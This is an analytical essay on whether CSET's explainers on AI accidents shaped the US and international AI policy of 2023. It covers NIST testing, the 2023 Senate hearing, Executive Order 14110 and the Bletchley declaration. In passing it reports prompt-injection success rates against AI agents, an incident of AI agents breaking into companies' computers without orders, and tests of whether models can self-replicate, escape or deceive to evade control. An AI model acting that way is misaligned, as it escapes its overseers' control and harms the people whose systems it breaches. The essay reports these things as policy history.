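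NIST's closest equivalent is Dioptra, free software first released in 2022 that measures how much attacks reduce a machine learning model's performance. It covers one part of robustness and does not supply the data and settings a hospital would need to find out how an ambulance program behaves on New Year's Day.

Government testing took a different direction in November 2023, when the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, days after the president's executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test models from both companies for skills such as hacking and biology. The institute wanted to know whether a model could do things that could be harmful, while Arnold and Toner had asked whether a system would fail at its job.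 In both cases, it is hard to prove anything with a limited number of tests.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security and on foreign models. Its work seems to have changed less than its name. That autumn the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that prompt injections were on average 12 times as likely to succeed against agents built on the most secure of them as against American frontier models. A federal agency had measured a robustness failure on standard tasks, which is close to what Arnold and Toner wanted. But the government chose the models, and only a few developers have had theirs tested.

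### Talking to rivals about accidents

Arnold and Toner's last recommendation is their vaguest. They thought research alliances and international standards bodies could be useful, and that preventing accidents "could even be an opportunity for engagement with China", which faced the same risks. For this they cite Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a CSET paper of December 2019. Imbrie and Kania looked at how countries that distrust each other could cooperate on safety, through talks between experts and between armed forces, and at what those countries could learn from earlier agreements on dangerous technology.

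In *AI and International Stability*, a CNAS report from January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps that reassure a rival without requiring either side to give up a weapon. They suggested rules for autonomous vehicles and weapons similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which governed how American and Soviet warships and aircraft behaved when they met at close quarters. Such rules would give a commander who saw a drone behave oddly some basis for judging whether it was malfunctioning or attacking. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted nuclear powers to promise to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

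Such measures suit accidents well because both sides lose from a war neither wanted. The main difficulty is verification. An inspector can count missiles, but software looks the same from outside whether or not it obeys a rule, and its owner can change it overnight. A country might also blame a deliberate provocation on a faulty machine. The naval agreement avoided some of these problems by regulating what ships did in plain view, and rules about how drones behave near another country's forces could do the same.

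Horowitz connects the think tanks with the government on this recommendation. He went to the Pentagon in 2022 to run its office for emerging capabilities, which oversaw a revision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The revised version, published on 25 January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic tests of weapons to reduce the chance that they will attack the wrong target. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

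Horowitz's move shows how people can bring their arguments into a new job, but it isn't evidence that his report changed the directive. The directive's main ideas, including the phrase about human judgment, date from 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted that first version while he worked at the Pentagon, so ideas had earlier moved from the government to CNAS. The directive covers only weapons. An Air Force program that recommends targets to human analysts, like Elendil in Arnold and Toner's story, could fall outside its strictest rules because a person gives the order.

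In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They say they will test military AI across its expected uses, train people to understand its limits, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments address the same concerns as the accident literature, and Horowitz's office worked on the text. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The first version included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, left it out. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle a year later.

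Contact with China on accidents themselves took longer. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The Americans called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese statement the next day called them an AI dialogue. The two sides are to meet again by November.

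Danzig asked for a channel like this in 2018, and Imbrie, Kania, Horowitz and Scharre all argued for something similar. The agreement also came two months after AI agents broke into companies' computers without anyone's orders, which gave both governments a more immediate reason to want a channel. Nobody involved has publicly credited the earlier reports. The channel's first real use will raise the same problem of trust as the Moscow-Washington hotline in Petrov's case. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing will have to decide whether to believe a message from Washington that it was an accident.

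## How the ideas reached officials before 2023

Reports can be useful even when nobody adopts their recommendations. An official who had learned from CSET how AI systems fail might have understood the frontier models of 2023 more quickly. The case that the explainers prepared officials in this way has four premises:

1. Officials came across the ideas before 2023.
2. The ideas changed what officials knew, or what their agencies built.
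3. That knowledge, or those institutions, also helped with frontier models.
4. Officials drew on them in the decisions of 2023.

The case holds only if all four premises are true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The first two premises concern the years through 2022.

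Preparation can mean awareness, a shared vocabulary, institutions, or people in the right posts. Each kind would leave different evidence, and for each, some weaker evidence is easy to mistake for proof.

| Preparation | Example | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A regulator knows that a program with a high average score can fail one group of patients | An official's own account, or a decision that cites the report | Press coverage; attendance at a launch |
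| Vocabulary | Officials write "specification" and mean the choice of objective | An official document that uses the terms in CSET's sense and credits CSET | Common words such as "robust" and "reliable" |
| Institutions | An agency has staff and equipment to test models | A drafting history or a participant's account that leads back to a report | A resemblance between the agency and a recommendation |
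| People | Someone who has studied AI failures advises a president | An account of how that person used the knowledge | A job title |

### What the trade press passed on

The explainers reached people who work in defence through the magazine *National Defense*, which covered both *Hacking AI* and *AI Accidents*. Its article on *Hacking AI*, Lohn's primer, correctly explained that attackers can make a system err, reveal secrets or stop working. CSET reproduced part of the article. Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, which covered *AI Accidents*, gave Arnold and Toner's definitions of robustness, specification and assurance almost word for word. Tadjdeh also interviewed Toner, who said that failure was more likely in the military than elsewhere and that robustness was a top concern there.

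Tadjdeh opened with the story in which a glare over the Bering Strait leads to a Chinese retaliatory strike. The story suited a defence magazine, but it would have left her readers thinking more about missiles than about hospitals or power stations.

A business reader might have met the ideas in *"AI Accidents" framework from the Georgetown University CSET*, which Daniel Pereira wrote in August 2021 for OODA Loop, a site on security and technology. Pereira recommended the brief to companies as a blueprint for recording their own AI accidents. He quoted the three definitions correctly but got the story of the chip factory wrong, saying that the managers asked for better energy efficiency instead of fewer unplanned outages. A ruined factory makes no chips, so it isn't efficient, and the reader loses the point that the program met its target perfectly.

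When CSET announced a new grant in 2021, it said that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI had all cited its research. It did not say which research. By then, CSET had published more than 120 reports, and only a handful explained how AI fails, so an official could have relied on CSET for years without reading any of the reports on AI failures.

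### The commission that wanted justified confidence

CSET's ideas seem most likely to have reached the government through the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). Matheny was a member of the Commission while he ran CSET. The Commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021, and one chapter covers when officials should trust an AI system.

NSCAI's *Chapter 7* covers many of the same topics as CSET's explainers. The Commission warned that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of what they can do, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. It also warned that attackers can exploit AI systems, and that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It asked for more research on robustness and interpretability, continuous testing, and systems that limit the damage when one part fails. It also wanted NIST to provide and regularly update standard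 measures.

Most of CSET's explainers came out too late to be a source for NSCAI's chapter. The Commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) already contained nearly the same chapter in January, two months before the first *Key Concepts* briefs and six months before *AI Accidents*. Only *Hacking AI* had come out by then, a month earlier. When Arnold and Toner asked NIST for standards and tests that July, they were partly repeating a request the Commission had already made.

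The notes to the draft chapter cite an international engineering standard, the Commission's own framework for responsible AI, and the work of government departments, but not CSET. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", and the Commission took the chapter's title from that phrase. CSET had taken its category of assurance from DeepMind. An official who wrote about "assurance" in 2021 could therefore have learned the word from an engineer rather than from CSET.

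The Commission did cite CSET elsewhere in the draft. In the introduction, it lists *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a November 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, among several sources on hackers' use of AI. It also cites testimony there on Chinese military innovation by Elsa Kania, who later co-wrote CSET's paper on AI safety among great powers. In the chapter on civil liberties, it recommends a book by James Baker, a member of CSET's founding team, for its discussion of the law on government searches. These citations support CSET's claim that it informed the Commission, but only on hackers, China and the law, not on how AI systems fail.

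The chapter also leaves out specification. The Commission described AI failures mainly as false alarms and missed detections, and wrote nothing there about systems that pursue a badly chosen objective. If Matheny or his colleagues had brought DeepMind's three categories to the Commission, specification would probably have appeared. The omission also left a gap in what officials learned, because specification is the category closest to the alignment problem.

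Footnotes can't settle the question, since people also learn from conversation. NSCAI says its commissioners and staff took part in "hundreds of discussions", and Matheny could easily have raised CSET's work in some of them. But Congress appointed him to the Commission in 2018, according to his biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. That was before CSET opened, so he may have taken as many ideas from the Commission to CSET as from CSET to the Commission.

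In October 2020, three other safety groups sent the Commission joint comments: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The comments praised the Commission's papers on the pandemic and urged it to include infectious disease and other "non-traditional" dangers in its main work (GCRI, FLI and CHAI 2020). CSET was therefore one of several groups that could have prompted commissioners to think about catastrophes.

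The Commission also wanted reliable AI for a different reason than Danzig did. He had warned that pursuing superiority would cause accidents. The Commission feared that unreliable systems would put people off using AI, and that delay would leave Americans facing "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". Inside Defense observed that the final report frames most of its recommendations around competition with China. The Commission did tell agencies to be quick without hurrying, but its main worry about haste was that it would reduce public confidence in AI.

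The Commission's language reached government agencies. By January 2021, two groups at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center had compared existing practice with the Commission's framework. In 2023 the National Academies quoted its words on justified confidence in a study of AI testing that the Air Force had requested. MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* quotes the same chapter for an audience of civilian officials. This evidence is stronger than any linking CSET's three categories to an official document.

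Some ideas have too many possible sources to trace. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* records that Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the White House science office spoke of the need to describe how AI systems fail and called for shared infrastructure to test them, similar to Arnold and Toner's testbed. She could have got the idea from them, from the Commission, from CSET's 2019 comment to NIST, or from engineers who had been short of test equipment for years.

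### Early official statements about extreme risk

Some officials were already considering far worse dangers than those in the explainers. On 22 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* stated that ministers took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a non-aligned one would pursue aims its makers didn't intend. The government promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments through its Office for AI, and to consider both narrow and more general AI as a security issue.

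The strategy's sentence about AGI is unlikely to have come from CSET's explainers. Arnold and Toner published two months before the strategy, but they wrote about software with a single job, and Rudner and Toner's brief on specification appeared three months after it. The sentence uses "non-aligned", a term from alignment research. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy to an influential 2017 report on the British AI industry and a roadmap from the AI Council, which advised ministers. The law firm CMS's summary, *National AI Strategy*, also mentions a House of Lords committee report from late 2020. This history explains why Britain had a strategy, but it remains unclear who proposed the sentence about AGI.

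One sentence in a ten-year plan about skills, data and investment is modest evidence of preparation. The promised assessments matter more because they gave civil servants a reason to study the subject, but they don't show how many people did the work or what those people concluded.

In the United States, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced it as a bill that June, but it is unclear whose advice they took. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could set back or end human civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies. AI falls into the last category, so the act covers AI accidents that are large enough. Only one or two of Arnold and Toner's stories approach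 that scale. The first assessment came out in 2024.

These two texts are strong evidence that governments had heard of catastrophic AI risk before 2023. They also weaken the case that the explainers prepared governments for it, because both texts used the language of extreme risk, which the explainers had largely avoided.

### From CSET to the White House

CSET sent people into government as well as reports. Several were in the White House soon after Joe Biden took office.

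| Person | Earlier work | White House role |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET; member of the NSCAI | Three senior posts on technology and national security, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow at CSET | Senior director for technology and national security |
| Ben Buchanan | Director of CSET's CyberAI project | Adviser on AI policy, on leave from Georgetown |
| Jeff Alstott | Programme manager at IARPA; commented on *Hacking AI* | Worked alongside Matheny |

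According to CSET, Matheny was deputy assistant to the president, deputy director for national security in the science office, and coordinator for technology at the National Security Council. He became head of RAND in July 2022, and Alstott also moved there. CSET described Chhabra's job as assessing America's competitive position in new technologies, which is quite different from preventing accidents.

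Buchanan is the most relevant of the four to frontier models. He was one of the CSET researchers who tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation, so at least one White House adviser had first-hand experience with a large language model before most officials had heard of one. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to report that Matheny hired him to help write the administration's AI policies. It also repeats Semafor's description of him as a key architect of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

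Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Critics still saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all of CSET's money, was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic later supported the chip limits. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued that AI advisers hired this way might serve their organisations' funders instead of the public.

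Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and was accountable only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner cautions that ties to CSET don't mean donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The monthly repayments also weaken the idea that a foundation was paying for a White House adviser, though they don't address Cruz's worry about loyalty.

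These careers are the best evidence for the second premise, but they support a claim about working at CSET, not one about the explainers. Buchanan didn't need a primer to learn about GPT-3, because he had run experiments on it. Matheny had managed intelligence research before he founded CSET. CSET gave them a place to do the work, colleagues, and a reputation that made them easy to appoint. The explainers may have helped with the reputation, but CSET could have prepared these officials without publishing anything for the public. The best-documented result of Buchanan's time in government was a policy about China, which may have had little to do with his knowledge of GPT-3.

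### Fellows in Congress

Congress has few staff who understand AI, and outside groups fill some of the gap by paying fellows' salaries. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science have run such programmes for years. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk and later worked at CSET, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs another. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first group of fellows.

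In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including CSET and RAND. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working with the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

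The critics in Bordelon's reporting objected mainly to the network's priorities and its funding. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought the network was drawing attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Raji also feared that licences would protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, and David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted fuller disclosure of who was paying.

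The people and organisations in the article disputed much of this:

- Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, that many of the groups it funded did not share its concern about catastrophe, and that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most.
- Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices.
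- CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.
- RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings, and that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

The senators' offices also described a more limited role for the fellows. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, while the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Heinrich's office said that senior staff supervised its fellow. Senate offices would be expected to say such things, but these statements are specific enough for a reporter to check.

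In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. A notice like this can attract people who are already worried about catastrophe, even if nobody screens applicants for that concern.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising Bordelon's story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" goes further than Bordelon's evidence, since he found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Skaggs's point still holds, because someone who met a fellow in a Senate office could know about Horizon without knowing who funded it.

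The fellowships matter much less for the years before 2023 than the article's title suggests. Horizon began in 2022, and most of the work Bordelon described took place in 2023. At most, a few fellows could have taught their offices something in the last months of 2022. CSET mentioned in 2021 that some of its staff were serving as fellows in Congress and federal agencies, but it gave no names or subjects, so this is little evidence of what they taught anyone.

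The complaint about neglected harms also fits the explainers badly. Arnold and Toner wrote about wrongful arrests and a biased hospital algorithm, and Rudner and Toner about discrimination in hiring. Their briefs covered such failures much more than human extinction, which is some evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy funded CSET to frighten Washington with distant dangers. The complaint applies better to work from 2023, when Dewey Murdick of CSET and Alstott, by then at RAND, testified to a Senate panel about long-term risks.

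RAND's part in Biden's executive order of October 2023 drew similar criticism. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises a second Politico report, which linked RAND to the order's reporting requirements. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz complained to Matheny that RAND had apparently had an "outsized role", but acknowledged that a RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and the coming order. The explainers lack a participant's account like this, but Matheny's concerns RAND's analyses, not CSET's briefs.

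### A community that shares its sources

Academic critics looked at the wider movement behind these organisations. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They examine four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, then realises that the same community is shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

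Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture whose ideas spread as its members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. Their account fits the career moves out of CSET better than it fits the explainers' readership, and it suggests that the reports may have mattered less than the hiring. But describing how people come to share a belief doesn't show that the belief caused a particular decision. Ahmed and colleagues also say the ideas entered the mainstream from 2022 onward, helped by money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the explainers had appeared by then.

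Horizon's defenders would dispute the idea of a single community. Zwetsloot told Politico that fellows held varied views on existential risk, and a person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes a middle position, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost them some of its strengths.

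CSET worked within a university, and its papers drew on journalists, engineers and studies of older accidents. But its explainers also relied partly on help from DeepMind and from Alstott, who later worked with Matheny at the White House and RAND. An official who heard similar warnings from a CSET analyst, a RAND expert and a Horizon fellow could easily have counted them as three independent opinions, even though the three might have had the same funder, read the same papers and worked in the same office.

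## Where the language and proposals of 2023 came from

The last premise is that officials drew on the explainers' ideas in 2023. They could have read every explainer and still ignored them when making decisions. This can be checked against three official texts from that year: the record of a Senate hearing on 16 May, the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed on 30 October, and the declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park in England two days later. If the explainers shaped these texts, some of the explainers' terms and proposals should appear in them, ideally ones that officials couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

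### Six months of warnings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a longtime critic of such systems, thought Microsoft should have withdrawn it. He later told the Senate that when Microsoft didn't, he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy.

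GPT-4 came out on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) describes the letter as a response to GPT-4. The institute was one of the groups that had advised the National Security Commission on AI in 2020.

The letter was discussed in the Senate, but its proposal found little support there. Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a call to halt all AI development, and Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him. Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to draw attention to the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked what developers were supposed to do when the six months ended. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause.

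On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Officials had good reason to listen to him, because he had helped to invent the technology and no longer worked for a company that sold it. But the abilities of the new language models had helped to change his mind, so his warning was partly a result of their release.

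On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who had written about hazardous capabilities in 2021, ran the centre. Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. It came out two weeks after the Senate hearing, so it can't have influenced the senators' questions.

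### What the senators asked

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of remarks he had never made. Software trained on his speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), three more senators said they or their staff had tried such tools. Amy Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet gave voters an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.

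Arnold and Toner would have called that an AI accident. In nearly three hours of spoken testimony, nobody used the word "accident" or mentioned CSET. The senators talked about harm, misinformation and manipulation. Many said they wanted to act early because Congress had failed to regulate social media in time, not because of AI research. They regretted Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. Senator Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late again.

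One exchange suggests that the idea of frontier-model risk was new to the chairman, Blumenthal. He read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could do "significant harm to the world", in many possible ways.

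Later, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day.

- Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for the riskiest uses of AI, with disclosure of a model's training data and an assessment of its likely effects.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before a product reached 100 million people, like the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and more money for safety research.
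- Altman wanted an agency to license work above a certain level of capability. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

Marcus's view was closest to Arnold and Toner's. He thought many of the risks came from unreliable systems, and he wanted research to make them trustworthy. Montgomery's approach would suit the software in Arnold and Toner's stories, since most of it does only one task. Altman's proposal addressed a problem they had barely described. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected in the future, not for the models of 2023.

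Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define which models needed a licence. Altman replied that the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, though Congress would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base the requirement on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. The trade-off is that before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until afterwards.

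Altman's proposals also suited OpenAI in some ways. He said regulation should fall hardest on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and leave room for start-ups, but Marcus warned that heavy rules could keep small companies out. In his written statement Altman asked for "licensing or registration requirements" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023), which was softer than the licensing plan he gave Kennedy. When he returned to the Senate two years later, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). His emphasis had changed more than his position, because he had told the senators in 2023 that regulation might let China overtake the United States.

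Altman's testimony impressed the chairman, Blumenthal. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him telling reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Both Blumenthal and Booker mentioned private conversations with Altman before the hearing. Blumenthal also added ten documents to the record, none of them from CSET. They included a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

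### The order and the declaration

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The term means a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, works in many settings, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

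Companies that developed such models had to tell the government how they trained and protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, if the cluster could in theory do 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed a cluster would need

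10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to train a model at the limit. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so training would take longer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the limit, so the rule was aimed at the next models rather than those on sale.

These provisions resemble Altman's testimony much more than *AI Accidents*, although the order called for reports from developers and did not require a licence. Other parts of the order deal with accidents. Agencies had 90 days to assess how AI could make power stations and other critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failures as well as attacks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to build NIST's voluntary framework into safety guidelines for the companies that run them. These measures cover the blackouts in Arnold and Toner's paper. Under a later section, the health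 department had to set up a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI, which would cover the paper's skin-cancer app if a hospital used it.

The order also called for testbeds, as Arnold and Toner had. But its testbeds were partly for dual-use foundation models, and it directed the Department of Energy to evaluate whether AI could help create nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code at Counsel Stack. A new order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

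Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It concentrates on the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It names two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse was already a familiar category. The second category is much narrower than "accident", the term an analyst in 2019 would have used, because it excludes failures that don't involve control, such as a cancer app that fails on dark skin.

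The declaration also mentions fairness, privacy and bias, though the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows that the British hosts had called the summit to discuss frontier AI. The government told Parliament in a written statement that it had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit and had launched an AI Safety Institute. Governments had taken on testing, as the explainers had hoped, but the British institute was to test frontier models.

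### Ten terms and their sources

Several terms in these texts had been used outside the explainers for years. An expert group advising the European Commission listed robustness in its draft guidelines for trustworthy AI in December 2018, and Trump told NIST in February 2019 to plan technical standards for AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors from universities, CNAS, OpenAI and elsewhere, recommended red-teaming. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed that an agency approve some algorithms before companies could sell them, and Marcus made a similar proposal six years later.

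The table gives the earliest policy-facing use found for each term, so someone else may have used it earlier. For the executive order, it records only where a term or idea appears.

| Term | Earliest policy use found | In the explainers of 2020–2022? | In the official texts of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Scharre at CNAS, 2016 | Yes, the main subject | Not in the spoken hearing or the declaration |
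| Robustness | EU expert group, 2018 | Yes, a main category | Only "robust", used loosely, in the hearing and the order |
| Incident reporting | Danzig at CNAS, 2018 | Yes, a recommendation | The order, for clinical errors |
| Testing standards | Trump's instruction to NIST, 2019 | Yes, a recommendation | All three, in different words |
| Red-teaming | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Yes, at the launch of Flournoy's report on testing | The hearing and the order |
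| Dangerous capabilities | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Not as a term, though CSET tested GPT-3 for disinformation | All three, in different words |
| Compute thresholds for models | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | No, though Lohn and Musser studied compute | The hearing and the order |
| Licensing | Tutt, 2017 | No | The hearing |
| Loss of control | Danzig, 2018, about technology in general | One sentence and a story about an autopilot | All three, in different words |
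| Frontier AI | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | No | The declaration throughout; the hearing in passing |

Officials could have found most of the terms that the explainers share with the official texts, such as testing standards, in many other places. The explainers almost never use the terms most distinctive of 2023. CSET's most distinctive word was "specification", meaning the choice of a system's objective. Neither the senators nor the governments at Bletchley used it that way, and the Bletchley declaration refers to "alignment" instead.

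Some invented figures illustrate how much these matches and gaps can prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the writer of an official text had read CSET's briefs. A reader of the briefs would use the word "robust" 95% of the time, and anyone else 90% of the time. Finding the word raises the chance that the writer had read the briefs from 50% to only 51%. Suppose also that a reader of the briefs would use "specification" in CSET's sense 20% of the time, and anyone else 1% of the time. Finding that word would raise the chance from 50% to 95%, but not finding it would lower the chance only to 45%. The missing vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that nobody had read the briefs, but better evidence that officials had not adopted CSET's way of sorting failures.

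The idea of testing AI models for self-replication is much easier to trace. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023, described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluators later became METR. They tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. In May Altman gave Kennedy self-replication as an example of a dangerous capability. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test for it, among other risks. In October the order required developers to report any tests they had done on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The idea went from an outside evaluator to a company to the government within eight months, without needing a think tank to explain it.

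### What officials said had persuaded them

The hearing record contains some of the best first-hand evidence, because the senators spoke before anyone knew what Congress or the White House would do. Hawley said that a year earlier they "couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Public attention was recent, but CSET had shown two years before the hearing that GPT-3 could write convincing disinformation. Hawley's first question to Altman was about a closely related danger, the use of language models to influence voters. He based it on a paper that researchers from MIT and Google had posted a month earlier.

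Members of the Biden administration gave similar accounts. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office in March 2023, according to a 2024 Wired interview with her. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press around the time of the order that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. Reed also recalled that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI system, and Reed said it gave the president more to worry about.

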